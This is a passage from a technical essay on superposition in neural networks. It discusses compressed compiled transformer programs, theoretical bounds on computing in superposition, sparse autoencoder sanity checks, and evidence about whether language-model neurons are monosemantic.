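Individual features in the reversal program are fairly sparse, though. In the version above, only 8 of the 45 entries (about 18%) are nonzero at any given position in the last layer. If the five numbers are equally likely, each token feature is active 20% of the time. Toy networks already shared dimensions at that level of sparsity. A larger vocabulary would make each token feature rarer.

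The program has no rarely used *variables*. Every position has an input token, a position and an output token, so at least three features are active at once, one from each variable. One variable's dimensions are therefore never free for another to use. The explanation is right in this sense, but it rules out only sharing between variables. The values of a single variable could still share dimensions, because only one of them is active at a time. With a suitable threshold, five values fit on a circle just as eight do, so the 15 values of the three variables could fit into six dimensions, two per variable.

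The compressed models could not apply such a threshold when reading the stream, because ReLU(Wᵀh) has no bias. ReLU removes negative interference but leaves positive interference, such as the 0.31 that neighbours among five evenly spaced directions add to each other's readouts. Without a bias, the reading is exact only if no two values of a variable have positive overlap. At most 2m directions in m dimensions can meet this condition, arranged as opposite pairs. The five values of each variable would therefore need three dimensions, for a total of nine in the last layer.

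Nine is still below 12, so in principle the last layer could have stored more features than dimensions even without a bias. If it had, F/m would probably have risen above 1, because an autoencoder like the one Bereska and colleagues used can represent opposite pairs and a circle. F/m didn't rise above 1, which suggests that training failed to find such an arrangement or that the arrangement doesn't work for the whole model. All layers share W, so a W that suits the output may disrupt an earlier step. Training also stopped at 100% accuracy, so it would not have gone on to find a better arrangement.

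Overlap can also help when variables are correlated, such as token x and is_x, even if they aren't sparse. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* describes how interference between such variables can be helpful. But this overlap exploits redundancy, so finding it in a compressed program wouldn't show that the model stores more than its dimensions allow.

### Experiments that would decide the matter

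The most informative experiment would use a program with many variables, perhaps 200, each of which stays at zero unless a particular trigger appears in the input. Tracr's numerical encoding suits this design because a variable at zero adds nothing to the residual stream. An experimenter could compress the 200 dimensions to 50 and change only how often the triggers occur. If the model uses superposition, the number of variables it can recover should rise well above 50 as triggers become rarer. Redundancy can't explain such a rise if the variables are independent.

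A control could separate the effect of mutually exclusive triggers from that of ordinary sparsity. In one version, each input would contain exactly one trigger, and in another, each trigger would appear independently with probability 1/200. The average activity would be the same, but only the independent version would require the model to handle more than one trigger at once.

The columns of W give the feature directions, so the experimenter doesn't need an autoencoder to find them. For each variable, the experimenter could measure how accurately its value can be recovered, then change the value and see whether the output responds correctly. Lindner and colleagues proposed the stricter test of predicting from the program, before compression, which features will share dimensions.

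The reader should have a trainable bias, and other losses are worth trying. *Compressed Computation under L4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* describes a network with 50 neurons that has to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. Trained with squared error, the network handled half of the features well and ignored the rest. Trained with higher powers of the error, which penalize large errors more, it handled all 100 about equally well. Both experiments on compiled models used squared error to match the layers' outputs. Squared error can't be the whole explanation for the missing superposition, though, since the original toy networks shared dimensions under it too.

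Good performance alone would not show whether a compressed model uses superposition. An earlier version of the 50-neuron network seemed to perform better than is possible without superposition. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced the advantage to an unintended term in the training targets that mixed the inputs. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed that term.

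Gupta and colleagues offer another possible test bed, a collection that includes 85 transformers trained to follow compiled programs. Training changes more than a single matrix W in these models, so it can rearrange their features more freely. But this also means the feature directions are no longer known, and an experimenter would have to estimate them.

The test program should also have several steps. *Circuits in Superposition 2* calculates that when many small programs share one network, the largest errors don't appear until the second layer. A network can place its inputs wherever is convenient, but every later step has to use values that already contain interference.

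*Rotations in Superposition* comes closest to the proposed experiment. It fits 557 small circuits, each four neurons wide, into a network with 1,000 neurons per layer, which would hold only 250 if each circuit had its own neurons. Each circuit repeatedly rotates a two-dimensional vector, but only when switched on. With one circuit active, all 557 did better than guessing for the first two rotations. With three active, at least one circuit failed on the first rotation. The weights were set by hand, however, so the result doesn't show whether training would find such an arrangement.

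## What does it take to compute, not just store, with features in superposition?

To run a program in several steps, a network must keep its variables apart and also compute with them. Each layer must read compressed features, combine them into new ones and write the results back in compressed form, accurately enough for the next layer to do the same. If every layer doubled the errors it received, an error of 0.01 would exceed 1 after seven layers.

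Computation in superposition means computing more nonlinear functions of sparse features than a layer has neurons, so several functions have to share a neuron. The experiments on compiled models tested only part of this, because they compressed the residual stream but kept all the compiled neurons. Some of those neurons are wasteful, such as the ones in Tracr's lookup tables that each handle a single pair of values.

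### All pairs from shared neurons

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, worked out how neurons could be shared for the same operation that Tracr's lookup neurons perform. The input is a list of n features, each 0 or 1, with at most k of them active. For every pair of features, such as French and dog, the layer has to make it possible to read off whether both are active. With one neuron per pair, 10,000 features would take 49,995,000 neurons. Their network needs far fewer:

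1. **Connect at random.** Each neuron reads each feature with weight 1 with a small probability q, and otherwise ignores it.
2. **Subtract 1 and apply a ReLU.** A neuron then stays at zero unless at least two of its features are active.
3. **Average.** To read "French and dog", take the average output of all the neurons that are connected to both features.

Suppose the layer has 100,000 neurons and q = 0.02. Each neuron reads about 200 features, and any two features have about 40 neurons in common. With k = 3 active features, these shared neurons give:

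| French and dog | Output of a shared neuron | Average readout |
|---|---|---|
| Both active | 1 plus the number of other active features it reads | 1.02 |
| One active | The number of other active features it reads | 0.04 |
| Neither active | The number of active features it reads minus 1, or 0 | 0.001 |

A single neuron's activation is ambiguous because thousands of pairs besides "French and dog" can contribute to it. Averaging over the 40 neurons resolves the ambiguity because other pairs rarely activate many of them.

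The readouts in the table are averages over the random connections, so the readouts for some pairs will be further off. To keep every readout within ε of the right answer, Hänni and colleagues use more connections, so that each pair shares about log⁴ n neurons. For a fixed k, the layer then needs on the order of log⁸ n/ε² neurons, which grows more slowly than any power of n. But we can't infer much about layers of realistic size from this growth rate. For a million features, log⁸ n is more than a billion, which is well below the 500 billion pairs but a thousand times the number of features.

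So far each input feature has had its own dimension. If the inputs are in superposition, the layer first has to read them approximately. This takes no extra neurons, because one matrix can both read the features and connect them randomly to neurons. However, each neuron also picks up a small reading error from every feature it is connected to, including the inactive ones. For nearly perpendicular directions in m dimensions, these errors add up to about √(kqn/m). With q close to 1/√m, as in the construction, the total is small only if m is well above n^(2/3). The paper's abstract gives the width as about n^(2/3) and one of its theorems gives about √n, both up to powers of log n. For this design, the estimate above supports n^(2/3).

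Requiring readouts to stay within ε is stricter than requiring a linear probe to detect the feature. A probe only needs a threshold that separates inputs with the feature from inputs without it, and the gap between the two groups can be arbitrarily small. Hänni and colleagues prove that two features can both pass this weaker test even when no MLP layer of any width can make their conjunction pass it. A layer's output can change only so fast as its input changes, so the layer can't respond reliably to an arbitrarily small gap. A probe can therefore detect a feature that the network can't use in its next step of computation.

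### Removing errors between layers

Stacking such layers would let errors grow, possibly exponentially. Hänni and colleagues therefore follow each layer of ANDs with a layer whose only job is to clean up:

1. Each feature gets a random set of about √(m/k) neurons, with a random sign for each neuron.
2. The layer reads every feature and adds its value, with the assigned sign, to the neurons in its set.
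3. Each neuron rounds its total to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2.
4. The next layer reads a feature by undoing the signs and averaging over its set.

The rounding uses only ReLUs. One step of the staircase is 3 ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3 ReLU(x − 2/3), which is 0 for x below 1/3 and 1 for x above 2/3. It turns 0.2 into 0 and 0.9 into 1, but leaves 0.5 at 0.5. Errors smaller than 1/3 therefore disappear, while larger ones can remain. Two active features can share a neuron without causing an error, since their total lies between −2 and 2. Three can cause an error, but this rarely happens with sets this small.

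After the cleanup, the remaining interference comes from overlaps between the new sets. As long as the earlier errors were small enough for the rounding to work, their size doesn't affect this interference, which is about √(k/m) up to logarithmic factors. By alternating the two kinds of layer, a network can run a program with n AND-type operations per step for a very large number of steps. This takes two layers per step and a width of about n^(2/3)k², up to powers of log n, and it succeeds on all but a negligible fraction of the inputs that keep every step sparse.

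The method depends on features being 0 or 1. It would suit Tracr's one-hot variables, but rounding to whole numbers would lose fractional values such as 1/3 and 1/2 in the output of frac_prevs. A finer staircase could preserve those values, but it would need more neurons and tolerate less error.

### Why computing costs more than storing

Adler and Shavit, in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, asked how few neurons a network needs to compute a chosen list of n′ ANDs when both its inputs and its outputs are in superposition. The same architecture must handle every possible list, with only the parameters changing between lists.

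The lower bound comes from counting these lists. With 1,000 input features there are 499,500 possible pairs, so there are about 2¹⁸⁹⁰⁰ ordered lists of 1,000 pairs. Different lists need different parameters, so the parameters must hold at least about 18,900 bits. At 8 bits per parameter, that is about 2,400 parameters, or a single square matrix with 49 rows.

In general, the parameters need on the order of n′ log n′ bits. If the network consists of a fixed number of m-by-m matrices with a fixed number of bits per entry, then m must be at least of order √(n′ log n′). The bound holds for any activation function, with as few as two active features, and even if the network gets a fixed fraction of inputs wrong. The known bound is weaker if the network may produce its outputs in any order.

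For the upper bound, Adler and Shavit built networks that compute any such list without error, using on the order of √n′ log n′ neurons and a constant number of layers. Their main technique gives each *output* a random set of neurons and sends both of its inputs there, whereas Hänni and colleagues give each *input* a random set. A bias of −1 and a ReLU compute the AND, and averaging over the set suppresses interference from other outputs. This works well when each input is needed for few outputs. The networks handle inputs needed for more than about n′^(1/4) outputs separately, because their signals would reach too many sets. The paper reports that later work by Adler, Alistarh and Shavit found the same technique in small networks trained by gradient descent.

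This table compares the widths for a million features, leaving out constants and, in the last row, powers of log n:

| Task | Order of width | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Store the features, with k fixed | log n | 14 |
| Compute any chosen list of a million ANDs: lower bound | √(n′ log n′) | 3,700 |
| The same: construction for two active features | √n′ log n′ | 13,800 |
| Run many steps with error correction, for k = 2 | n^(2/3)k² | 40,000 |

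A layer of m neurons can store a number of features exponential in m, but it can compute at most about m²/log m chosen functions. Storing a feature requires no information about what the network will do with it, because random directions work for any set of features. For computation, the weights must specify each function, which takes about log n′ bits, and m² weights hold only about m² bits.

Hänni and colleagues make all 500 billion pairs readable from a layer that can be narrower than this lower bound allows. The bound doesn't apply because their layer always computes every pair, so its weights don't have to encode which pairs to compute. Whoever reads the layer chooses the pairs, and needs a separate reading vector with m entries for each one. If the next layer has to receive a particular million of these ANDs as its own compressed features, the weights must encode that selection, and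 the bound applies.

The upper bound assumes that very few features are active at once. Allowing up to k active features multiplies the number of neurons in Adler and Shavit's construction by about k2ᵏ log n, and at k = 20, k2ᵏ alone is about 21 million. They point out that some sparsity is probably unavoidable. If one layer could compute arbitrary lists of ANDs on *all* inputs with even slightly fewer neurons than outputs, it would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, a standard assumption about how fast certain search problems can be solved.

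### Packing many programs into one network

A sorting program requires much more than individual ANDs. Bushnaq and Mendel address the more general problem in Apollo Research's *Circuits in Superposition* (2024). They combine many small networks, each with its own weights and task, into one large network that can run any few of them at a time. This is the closest theoretical counterpart to compressing compiled programs, because the small networks are given and nothing needs to be trained.

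Suppose a large network with m neurons per layer has to run T small circuits, each c neurons wide. If every circuit had its own neurons, T could be at most m/c. The corrected scheme in *Circuits in Superposition 2* instead copies each circuit neuron onto a set of several neurons in the large network, and any two circuits share at most one neuron per set. The network recovers a circuit neuron's value by averaging over its set. With ten neurons per set, an active circuit can therefore shift another circuit's value by at most a tenth of its own signal. The scheme reshuffles the sets between layers so that the same circuits don't keep interfering with each other.

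The original calculation needed correcting because it underestimated how errors spread through several layers. An active circuit leaks a little signal into circuits that should be inactive, and in the next layer those circuits' weights send some of it back. Only k circuits are active, but the weights of all T are always present, so the returning errors can add up from many sources. Without suppression, errors would grow by a factor of about √(Tc/m) per layer, so they would double at every layer if the small circuits had four times as many neurons in total as the large network.

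The scheme avoids this by requiring each circuit to ignore small disturbances while it is inactive. Neurons that serve only inactive circuits then stay at zero and pass nothing on. The typical error in an active circuit at layer ℓ, for ℓ of 2 or more, becomes

√((ℓ − 1)kTc²/m²)

This now grows only with the square root of depth. Each layer of a small circuit has c² weights and each layer of the large network has m², so Tc²/m² is the ratio of the small circuits' total weights to the large network's. The small circuits together must have fewer parameters than the network they share, which agrees with Adler and Shavit's counting argument. As Bushnaq and Mendel put it, activations can be in superposition but parameters can't.

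*Rotations in Superposition* tested the corrected scheme with hand-set weights. According to a comment published with it, the scheme works when Tc²/m² is below 0.004. With m = 1,000 and c = 4, that allows 250 circuits, exactly as many as would fit if each had its own neurons. The 557 circuits in the experiment described earlier exceeded this limit, which helps explain why they degraded after so few steps. With m = 10,000, the same rule would allow 25,000 circuits, while only 2,500 would fit without sharing neurons. The benefit of sharing grows with width, so small experiments may miss it even if the theory is right.

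Bushnaq and Mendel suggest building a more advanced version of Tracr on this basis, to produce models with known programs in superposition. It would suit a library of programs better than a single one. In the compiled program that reverses a list, every variable has a value at every position, so if that program were divided into small circuits, all of them would always be active. If a network held thousands of separate programs and each input needed only two or three, few circuits would be active at once. The constructions also cover only MLPs so far, while RASP programs rely on attention to move information between positions. Bushnaq and Mendel expected the scheme to extend to transformers but had not yet worked out how errors behave in attention layers.

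### One hundred functions in fifty neurons

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. The main test case for training has been the original version of the 50-neuron network mentioned earlier, which Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025. Each of its 100 inputs is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1. The network has to output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each input xᵢ. A residual connection carries xᵢ past the neurons, so the 50 neurons have to compute 100 ReLU functions.

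If each neuron computes only one function, the network can compute 50 of the 100 functions exactly and output zero for the rest. The average of ReLU(x)² over x between −1 and 1 is 1/6, and the network misses half of the functions, so the expected squared error per active input is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network had an error of about 0.06 and treated all 100 inputs roughly alike, which looked like computation in superposition.

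*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, by Bhagat and colleagues, found that the mixing term behind this advantage came from the residual connection. Braun and colleagues had stored the 100 inputs along random directions in 1,000 dimensions. Those directions are only nearly perpendicular, with typical overlaps of about 0.03, so the residual connection slightly mixes the inputs. To correct for this, the neurons have to produce ReLU(x) + Mx, where M is a 100-by-100 table of small numbers that mixes each input into the other outputs.

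Surprisingly, this extra work makes the task easier. M strengthens the target along some directions of the input space and weakens it along others. A network with too few neurons can then fit the strong directions and ignore the weak ones, where errors add less to the loss. This explanation fits the trained weights, since the directions that the 50 neurons read and write lie mostly in the part of the space that M strengthens.

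When Bhagat and colleagues removed M, training never beat the naive error of 0.083. As they made M larger, the error fell almost in proportion, then rose again once M became too large. To test whether M only helped training get started, they took a network trained with M and continued training it without M. Its error immediately rose to the naive level or above. Weights they derived from M alone, without training, also beat the naive solution, though they did not closely resemble the trained weights. The researchers had not fully worked out how the trained network operates, which is why the paper's title includes "probably".

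Their result removed the evidence for superposition in this network, but left open whether another way of training would produce it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried one in *Compressed Computation under L4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026). They dropped the residual connection, and with it M, and trained on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. An example shows why the power could matter. Suppose a network can either get 50 outputs exactly right and the other 50 wrong by 1, or get all 100 wrong by 0.75. The squared errors add up to 50 and 56, so the loss is lower if the network computes only half of the functions. The fourth powers add up to 50 and 32, so the loss is lower if it approximates all 100.

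With two inputs active on average, training with the fourth power made the network share neurons between inputs. Each input strongly activates five to seven neurons and slightly suppresses the others, and each neuron is used for ten to twelve inputs. The network reads each output from nearly the same neurons that the corresponding input activates. When the researchers moved one input's pattern of activity onto a second input's neurons, the network produced the second input's output, so an input is identified by which neurons it activates.

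They also rebuilt the network using only the list of which neurons each input activates and three numbers, which set the strong weights, the weak weights and the strength of the readout. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network. The ratio was 1.12 with a list they designed, which used five neurons per input and little overlap, and 1.90 with a purely random list. These patterns resemble the random connections that Hänni and colleagues proposed, so training can find something of this general kind.

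This is good evidence that one trained layer can compute more functions than it has neurons, at least approximately. The outputs are systematically too small because shrinking them reduces interference with inactive outputs, so whether the layer computes all 100 functions depends on how much error one allows. The functions are also all the same simple ReLU, and no later layer has to use the results.

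Training might find different circuits if the network had a second layer. In *Compressed Computation* (2025), Newgas trained a single layer to make all pairwise ANDs readable and found dense circuits, whereas the theoretical constructions connect each feature to only a few neurons. In preliminary experiments mentioned in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, one-layer networks also spread each circuit over many neurons, but the connections were sparse when noise was added to the input to imitate errors from an earlier layer. These experiments are weak evidence because the networks were trained with squared error, which one of the post's writers considers the wrong loss for the purpose.

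### Readable without being used

Even a layer that nobody has trained makes all pairwise ANDs readable. Hänni and colleagues prove this for a ReLU layer with random normal weights and no biases. To read "French and dog", call a neuron "matching" if its weights for French and dog have the same sign, and "opposed" if they don't. The readout is the average output of the matching neurons minus that of the opposed ones. If no other features are active and the weights have a standard deviation of 1, the averages are:

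| Active features | Matching neurons | Opposed neurons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| French only | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Dog only | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

When only French is active, a neuron's output doesn't depend on its weight for dog, so neurons whose two weights have the same sign and neurons whose weights have opposite signs have the same average output. When both features are active, the weights reinforce each other in the first group and partly cancel in the second, so the averages differ by 0.47. With 10,000 neurons, random variation in this difference is typically below 0.02. The ReLU is essential, because both averages would be zero in a purely linear layer. For 1,000 features, this one random layer makes 499,500 conjunctions readable, although no step of any program needs them. Other active features add background that also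 cancels on average, but they weaken the signal roughly in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the number of active features.

Conjunctions may be detectable even before the layer. If a probe can read French and dog accurately from the residual stream, it can add the two readouts and check whether the total exceeds 1.5. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculated how wide a layer must be for this to work for all pairs at once, with random directions and random sparse inputs. For a million features with 20 active, their leading-order formulas give about 3,200 dimensions if the probes use the best weights and threshold and must all be correct with high probability. Requiring the *expected* number of errors to vanish, with the threshold at 1.5, raises this to about 5,400. But the calculation assumes a separate threshold unit for each of the 500 billion pairs, so it describes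 what can be read from a stored vector, not what a network of that width can compute.

No threshold on a weighted sum of two features can detect their "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of them is active. After a random ReLU layer, a threshold on a weighted sum of the layer's outputs can detect it, because the exclusive or equals the sum of the two features minus twice their conjunction. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain a 2024 finding by Marks that linear probes can detect the exclusive or of arbitrary features in language models, even if the models learned nothing about these combinations.

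A successful probe is therefore poor evidence that a network computes a conjunction for use in later steps. Counting how many functions a linear reader could extract is also poor evidence, since it could extract many from random layers. Compiled programs offer a useful control because the program specifies which conjunctions later steps need. An experimenter could test whether a method for finding features distinguishes these from conjunctions that are just as easy to read but that no step uses.

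## How much does this tell us about trained language models?

In a compressed compiled model, each column of W is the direction of a feature that the compiler has labelled, so an experimenter can look up which directions overlap. A trained language model has no such labels. Researchers can record its activations h, but they know neither the feature values f nor the directions in W. Compressed sensing requires W to find f, while dictionary learning tries to find both. Many claims about superposition in language models depend on how well dictionary learning works.

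### Estimating the directions

Sparse autoencoders are the most common tool for this. Anthropic (2023) made the case for moving away from neurons, arguing that they are not a natural unit for people to understand because many are polysemantic. An autoencoder offers a larger set of learned units in their place:

z = ReLU(Ah + b), ĥ = Dz + c

The columns of D are its estimates of the feature directions, and the entries of z are its estimates of the feature values. In the standard version, training adjusts A, b, D and c to minimise

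|h − ĥ|² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

averaged over many activation vectors. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second charges for activity, so a unit should only switch on when it improves the reconstruction enough to pay for itself.

If a few active units reconstruct h fairly well, that is only weak evidence that any of their directions are the true ones, because a solver with enough directions to choose from can do the same with random ones. In a rough calculation with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the direction that best matches a given vector h typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with it, which accounts for about 12% of its squared length. The solver can then find the best match for the remainder, and so on. After 20 directions, it has accounted for roughly 80 to 90% of h, although the directions have nothing to do with how h came about.

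### A test with 3,200 known directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and made artificial activations by adding up about 20 at a time, with varying strengths. They then trained four types of autoencoder, each with 3,200 units and a target of 20 active units, and checked how many of the true directions each found. For the clearest failure, they counted a direction as found if its cosine with some unit's direction was above 0.8.

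The four types differ in how they keep activity sparse. TopK keeps a fixed number of the most active units on every input. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more units than others. JumpReLU learns activation thresholds, and Matryoshka arranges its units in a hierarchy.

| Frequency of the features | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU and Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally frequent | 99.9% found | 3 of 3,200 found | almost none found |
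| Very unequal | 43% found | 7–9% found | 7–9% found |

In the first setting, the three types that failed still explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, which researchers would normally consider reasonable. In the second, all four explained about 71%, even though one found 43% of the directions and the others found fewer than 10%. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit, which makes it harder for training to find other ways of representing the data.

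The artificial test is hard in one respect, because it has only 100 dimensions. By the threshold of 2k log(n/m), basis pursuit would need about 139 to recover most signals with 20 active features, even if it knew the true W. The same paper's autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B have 73,728 units for 2,304 dimensions, and with 160 units active, the same formula gives a minimum of about 1,110 dimensions. If the model had as many features as the autoencoders have units, recovering them should be easier than in the artificial test, but nobody knows how many it has. TopK's near-perfect result also shows that the activations in the artificial test contained enough information to find the directions, so too few dimensions can't explain why the other three types did worse.

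The second setting is more like language, where some features are far more common than others. The most frequent features occurred on about one input in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000. The autoencoders mostly found the frequent ones. If they found exactly the most frequent ones, the top 7 to 9% would account for 50 to 59% of all feature activity, and TopK's 43% would account for almost 99%. That is enough to describe what a model usually does, but not to give safety researchers the complete list of features they wanted.

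There are no true directions to compare with in real language models, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with ones whose training they restricted. They froze the encoder or the directions at random values in some, and let each direction turn by at most 37 degrees from its random starting point in others. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability (against 0.90 for fully trained ones), 0.69 for detecting named concepts with a few units (against 0.72), and 0.73 for targeted edits to the model's behaviour (against 0.72).

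I would not conclude from this that the units of a trained autoencoder are arbitrary.

A turn of 37 degrees is large in a space of 2,304 dimensions. A random direction has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given feature, and turning it by 37 degrees can raise that to about 0.6. The autoencoders with frozen directions could also learn when each unit should switch on. Still, the comparison shows that good scores on these tests are compatible with mostly random directions.

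### Recovering the variables of a compiled program

Compressed compiled models could provide a more realistic test, because they have known directions and also run a program. In 2023, Lindner and colleagues proposed compressing a compiled model and then trying to undo the compression with dictionary learning. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* did part of this by training autoencoders on compressed reversal and sorting models. But it used the autoencoders to count features, which doesn't show whether their units correspond to the program's variables.

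Such a test would need careful scoring, because even an ideal method could not recover the compiler's directions exactly. Suppose a model stores a token and a position, each with five possible values, so every activation is the sum of a token direction and a position direction, h = tᵢ + pⱼ. Adding the same vector to all five token directions and subtracting it from all five position directions leaves every activation unchanged. Each activation is still the sum of exactly two directions, so sparsity gives no reason to prefer the compiler's original set.

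An autoencoder might also merge the variables, using 25 units to represent each combination of token and position separately. If tᵢ and pⱼ are perpendicular and have length 1, two separate units have a total activation of 2, but a single unit for the pair has an activation of only 1.41. The penalty on activity therefore favours 25 units that each represent a pair over ten that each represent an actual value. This probably didn't happen in the compressed reversal models, since it would have raised the number of effective features to about 25, and the measured number was about 12.

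A fair test would compare when the units are active with the values of the program's variables, instead of comparing directions. The experimenter could then change one variable and check whether only the matching units respond.

### Compound words

Gurnee and colleagues' work on compound words is still the most concrete evidence for superposition in a language model's neurons. They tested 21 two-word phrases and identified three neurons that together detect "social security", which they believed was the first example of neuron superposition found in a real language model.

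They also found an indirect sign of it in the weights. Packing many features into few dimensions requires large weights and strongly negative biases, as in the reader for values on a circle. In the seven models they studied, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, this combination was strongest in roughly the first quarter of the layers. This is only suggestive, because a neuron that detects a single rare phrase also needs a negative bias to stay inactive on other text.

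Compound words are an especially easy case because the phrases are mutually exclusive, like the values of a single variable in a compiled program. The finding is good evidence that language models use this form of sharing, but much weaker evidence about the features that need sparsity, which are those that can be active together, such as a text's language and its topic.

Gurnee and colleagues are also cautious about the general inference, because a combination of simpler features can look like superposition. For example, a feature for athletes could be the union of separate neurons for different sports. Researchers can often rule this out by checking whether only one of the neurons responds to each athlete, but no such check works when a feature requires several simpler ones at once.

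### Thousands of features in 512 dimensions

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* also applied its entropy-based count to Pythia-70M, the smallest of these models. The paper gives two different results for the second MLP layer. The text reports 5,600 effective features, from an autoencoder with 21,000 active units, while a figure caption gives 10,000 features, which it describes as 20 times the number of neurons.

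The factor of 20 is also easy to misread as a ratio per neuron. It implies a width of about 500, which matches the 512 dimensions of the residual stream that the layer writes to. The layer has 2,048 neurons, so the ratio per neuron would be 4.9, or 2.7 with the lower count. The lower count gives 10.9 per stream dimension.

All of these ratios are well above 1, but they don't establish superposition, because an autoencoder can produce high counts from data that has no features at all. Suppose the activations were random noise in 100 dimensions, spread equally in every direction. An autoencoder with 3,200 units could reconstruct much of this noise using 20 units at a time. By symmetry, it would use all its units about equally, so the measured ratio would be about 32 features per dimension.

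Comparing layers within the model is safer, and the paper recommends using the measure this way. The count rises in the early layers, peaks in the second MLP layer, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. Gurnee and colleagues found one of their clearest polysemantic neurons in the same layer of the same model. It responded to many phrases, including "prime factors" and "International Coven". Two quite different methods therefore suggest that neurons are shared most in the early layers.

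### The case for clean neurons

The late-2026 work on neurons challenges this picture. Cammarata re-examined the image-model circuit that introduced the word "superposition" to the field, in which a car feature appeared to spread across neurons for dogs. This was originally interpreted as the network storing the car feature there for later neurons to retrieve. Cammarata now argues that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the structure this interpretation requires.

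He also retrained the image model with architectural changes that help deep layers learn. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost zero to 99–100%, with the same training data and model size. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, neurons in smaller versions represented broader categories, such as one neuron for many types of car, rather than combining unrelated features. The toy networks, by contrast, responded to a shortage of dimensions by making features overlap.

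According to Cammarata, most of the remaining mixed neurons in language models start with one meaning and expand to related ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In the preliminary audits, roughly 90% of neurons had one main role, about 7% had two related roles, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one thing. This is the old problem of defining a feature, and it limits how much we can conclude from the 90% figure.

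Measurements that don't rely on counting meanings are more informative. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in part of a language model to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, a judge model could distinguish passages the neuron responds to from random text with 95% accuracy. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as the units of sparse autoencoders.

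Shone and Dunlap ran a sharper test by looking at neurons' outputs. An active neuron always adds a positive or negative multiple of the same vector to the residual stream. If the neuron helped to compute two unrelated features, that vector should contain something of both. They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is evidence against simple sharing, where a neuron serves two or three features strongly. It may be less informative about the arrangement in the 50-neuron toy network, where each neuron served ten to twelve inputs, because a weak mixture of a dozen concepts might not show up as two clear ones.

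Linsefors gives theoretical reasons to expect the same result. Superposition in the neurons as well as the residual stream would cause too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the superposition saved. A method that splits a model's weights into working parts also found fewer parts in the MLP layers than there were neurons. That fits the counting argument from computation in superposition that a network can't compute more than its weights can specify.

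How far these results extend is still in dispute. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the test of removing weak activations to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number, to keep the loss within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Explaining a single prediction could therefore involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, even though each may well be easy to describe on its own.

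### Clean neurons need a crowded stream

If the neurons are clean, the case for superposition in the residual stream is stronger. Llama-3.1-8B, the model in which Shone and Dunlap found the neuron for "John", has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or about 459,000, and they all write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions. If even one neuron in 50 contributed a concept that no other neuron does, the stream would receive about 9,200 different concepts, more than twice as many as it has dimensions, so their directions would have to overlap.

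This argument shows that many neurons write along overlapping directions, but superposition also requires that later layers can read the concepts separately. The figures for Gemma 3 suggest that they can't read all of them. The largest model's stream has 5,376 dimensions, and about 286,000 neurons contribute to it on a typical token. No decoder could recover that many independent values from so few numbers. Either most of these contributions repeat each other, or later layers use their sums rather than the individual values.

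There is also evidence that directions in the stream don't always combine as the formula h = Wf requires. Hewitt trained two steering vectors that each pushed a language model towards a different task. Adding both to the activations made the model do a third, unrelated task, instead of the expected two tasks or a mixture of the two. This shows that a direction's effect when added alone is a poor guide to what it represents. But Hewitt trained the vectors to have this combined effect, so the result doesn't show that a model's own features combine this way.

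Perhaps the best evidence that overlapping directions can carry separate meanings comes from older word embeddings. Researchers merged pairs of unrelated words, so they knew in advance which meanings each merged word's embedding should contain. Nobody knows this in advance for the residual stream of a language model.

### What compiled models leave out

Compiled models are useful mainly because we know how they work, but Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that they differ a lot from trained ones. RASP programs turn a sequence into a definite output, whereas a language model produces a probability for every possible next token. Many of a language model's components only make some tokens slightly more or less likely, which RASP can't express. RASP's attention patterns are also binary, which limits the algorithms it can describe.

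The layout of the weights is also unrealistic. Tracr aligns every feature with its own axis, so a method for finding features could succeed just by reporting the axes. Rotating the stream would remove this shortcut, and compression removes it more thoroughly. Lindner and colleagues therefore regard compiled models as a minimum standard. A method that fails on them is unlikely to be reliable, but passing doesn't show that it works on language models. They add that a good method could also fail if it relies on a property of trained models that compiled ones lack.

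For superposition, the most important difference may be size. Random directions typically overlap by 0.29 in 12 dimensions, about the width at which the reversal program had no redundancy left, and by 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. Three active features already interfere seriously in the small model, while the large one could have dozens active with little interference. The constructions for computing in superposition also bring large benefits only in wide networks. A small compiled program that doesn't develop superposition is therefore weak evidence about whether a wide network would.

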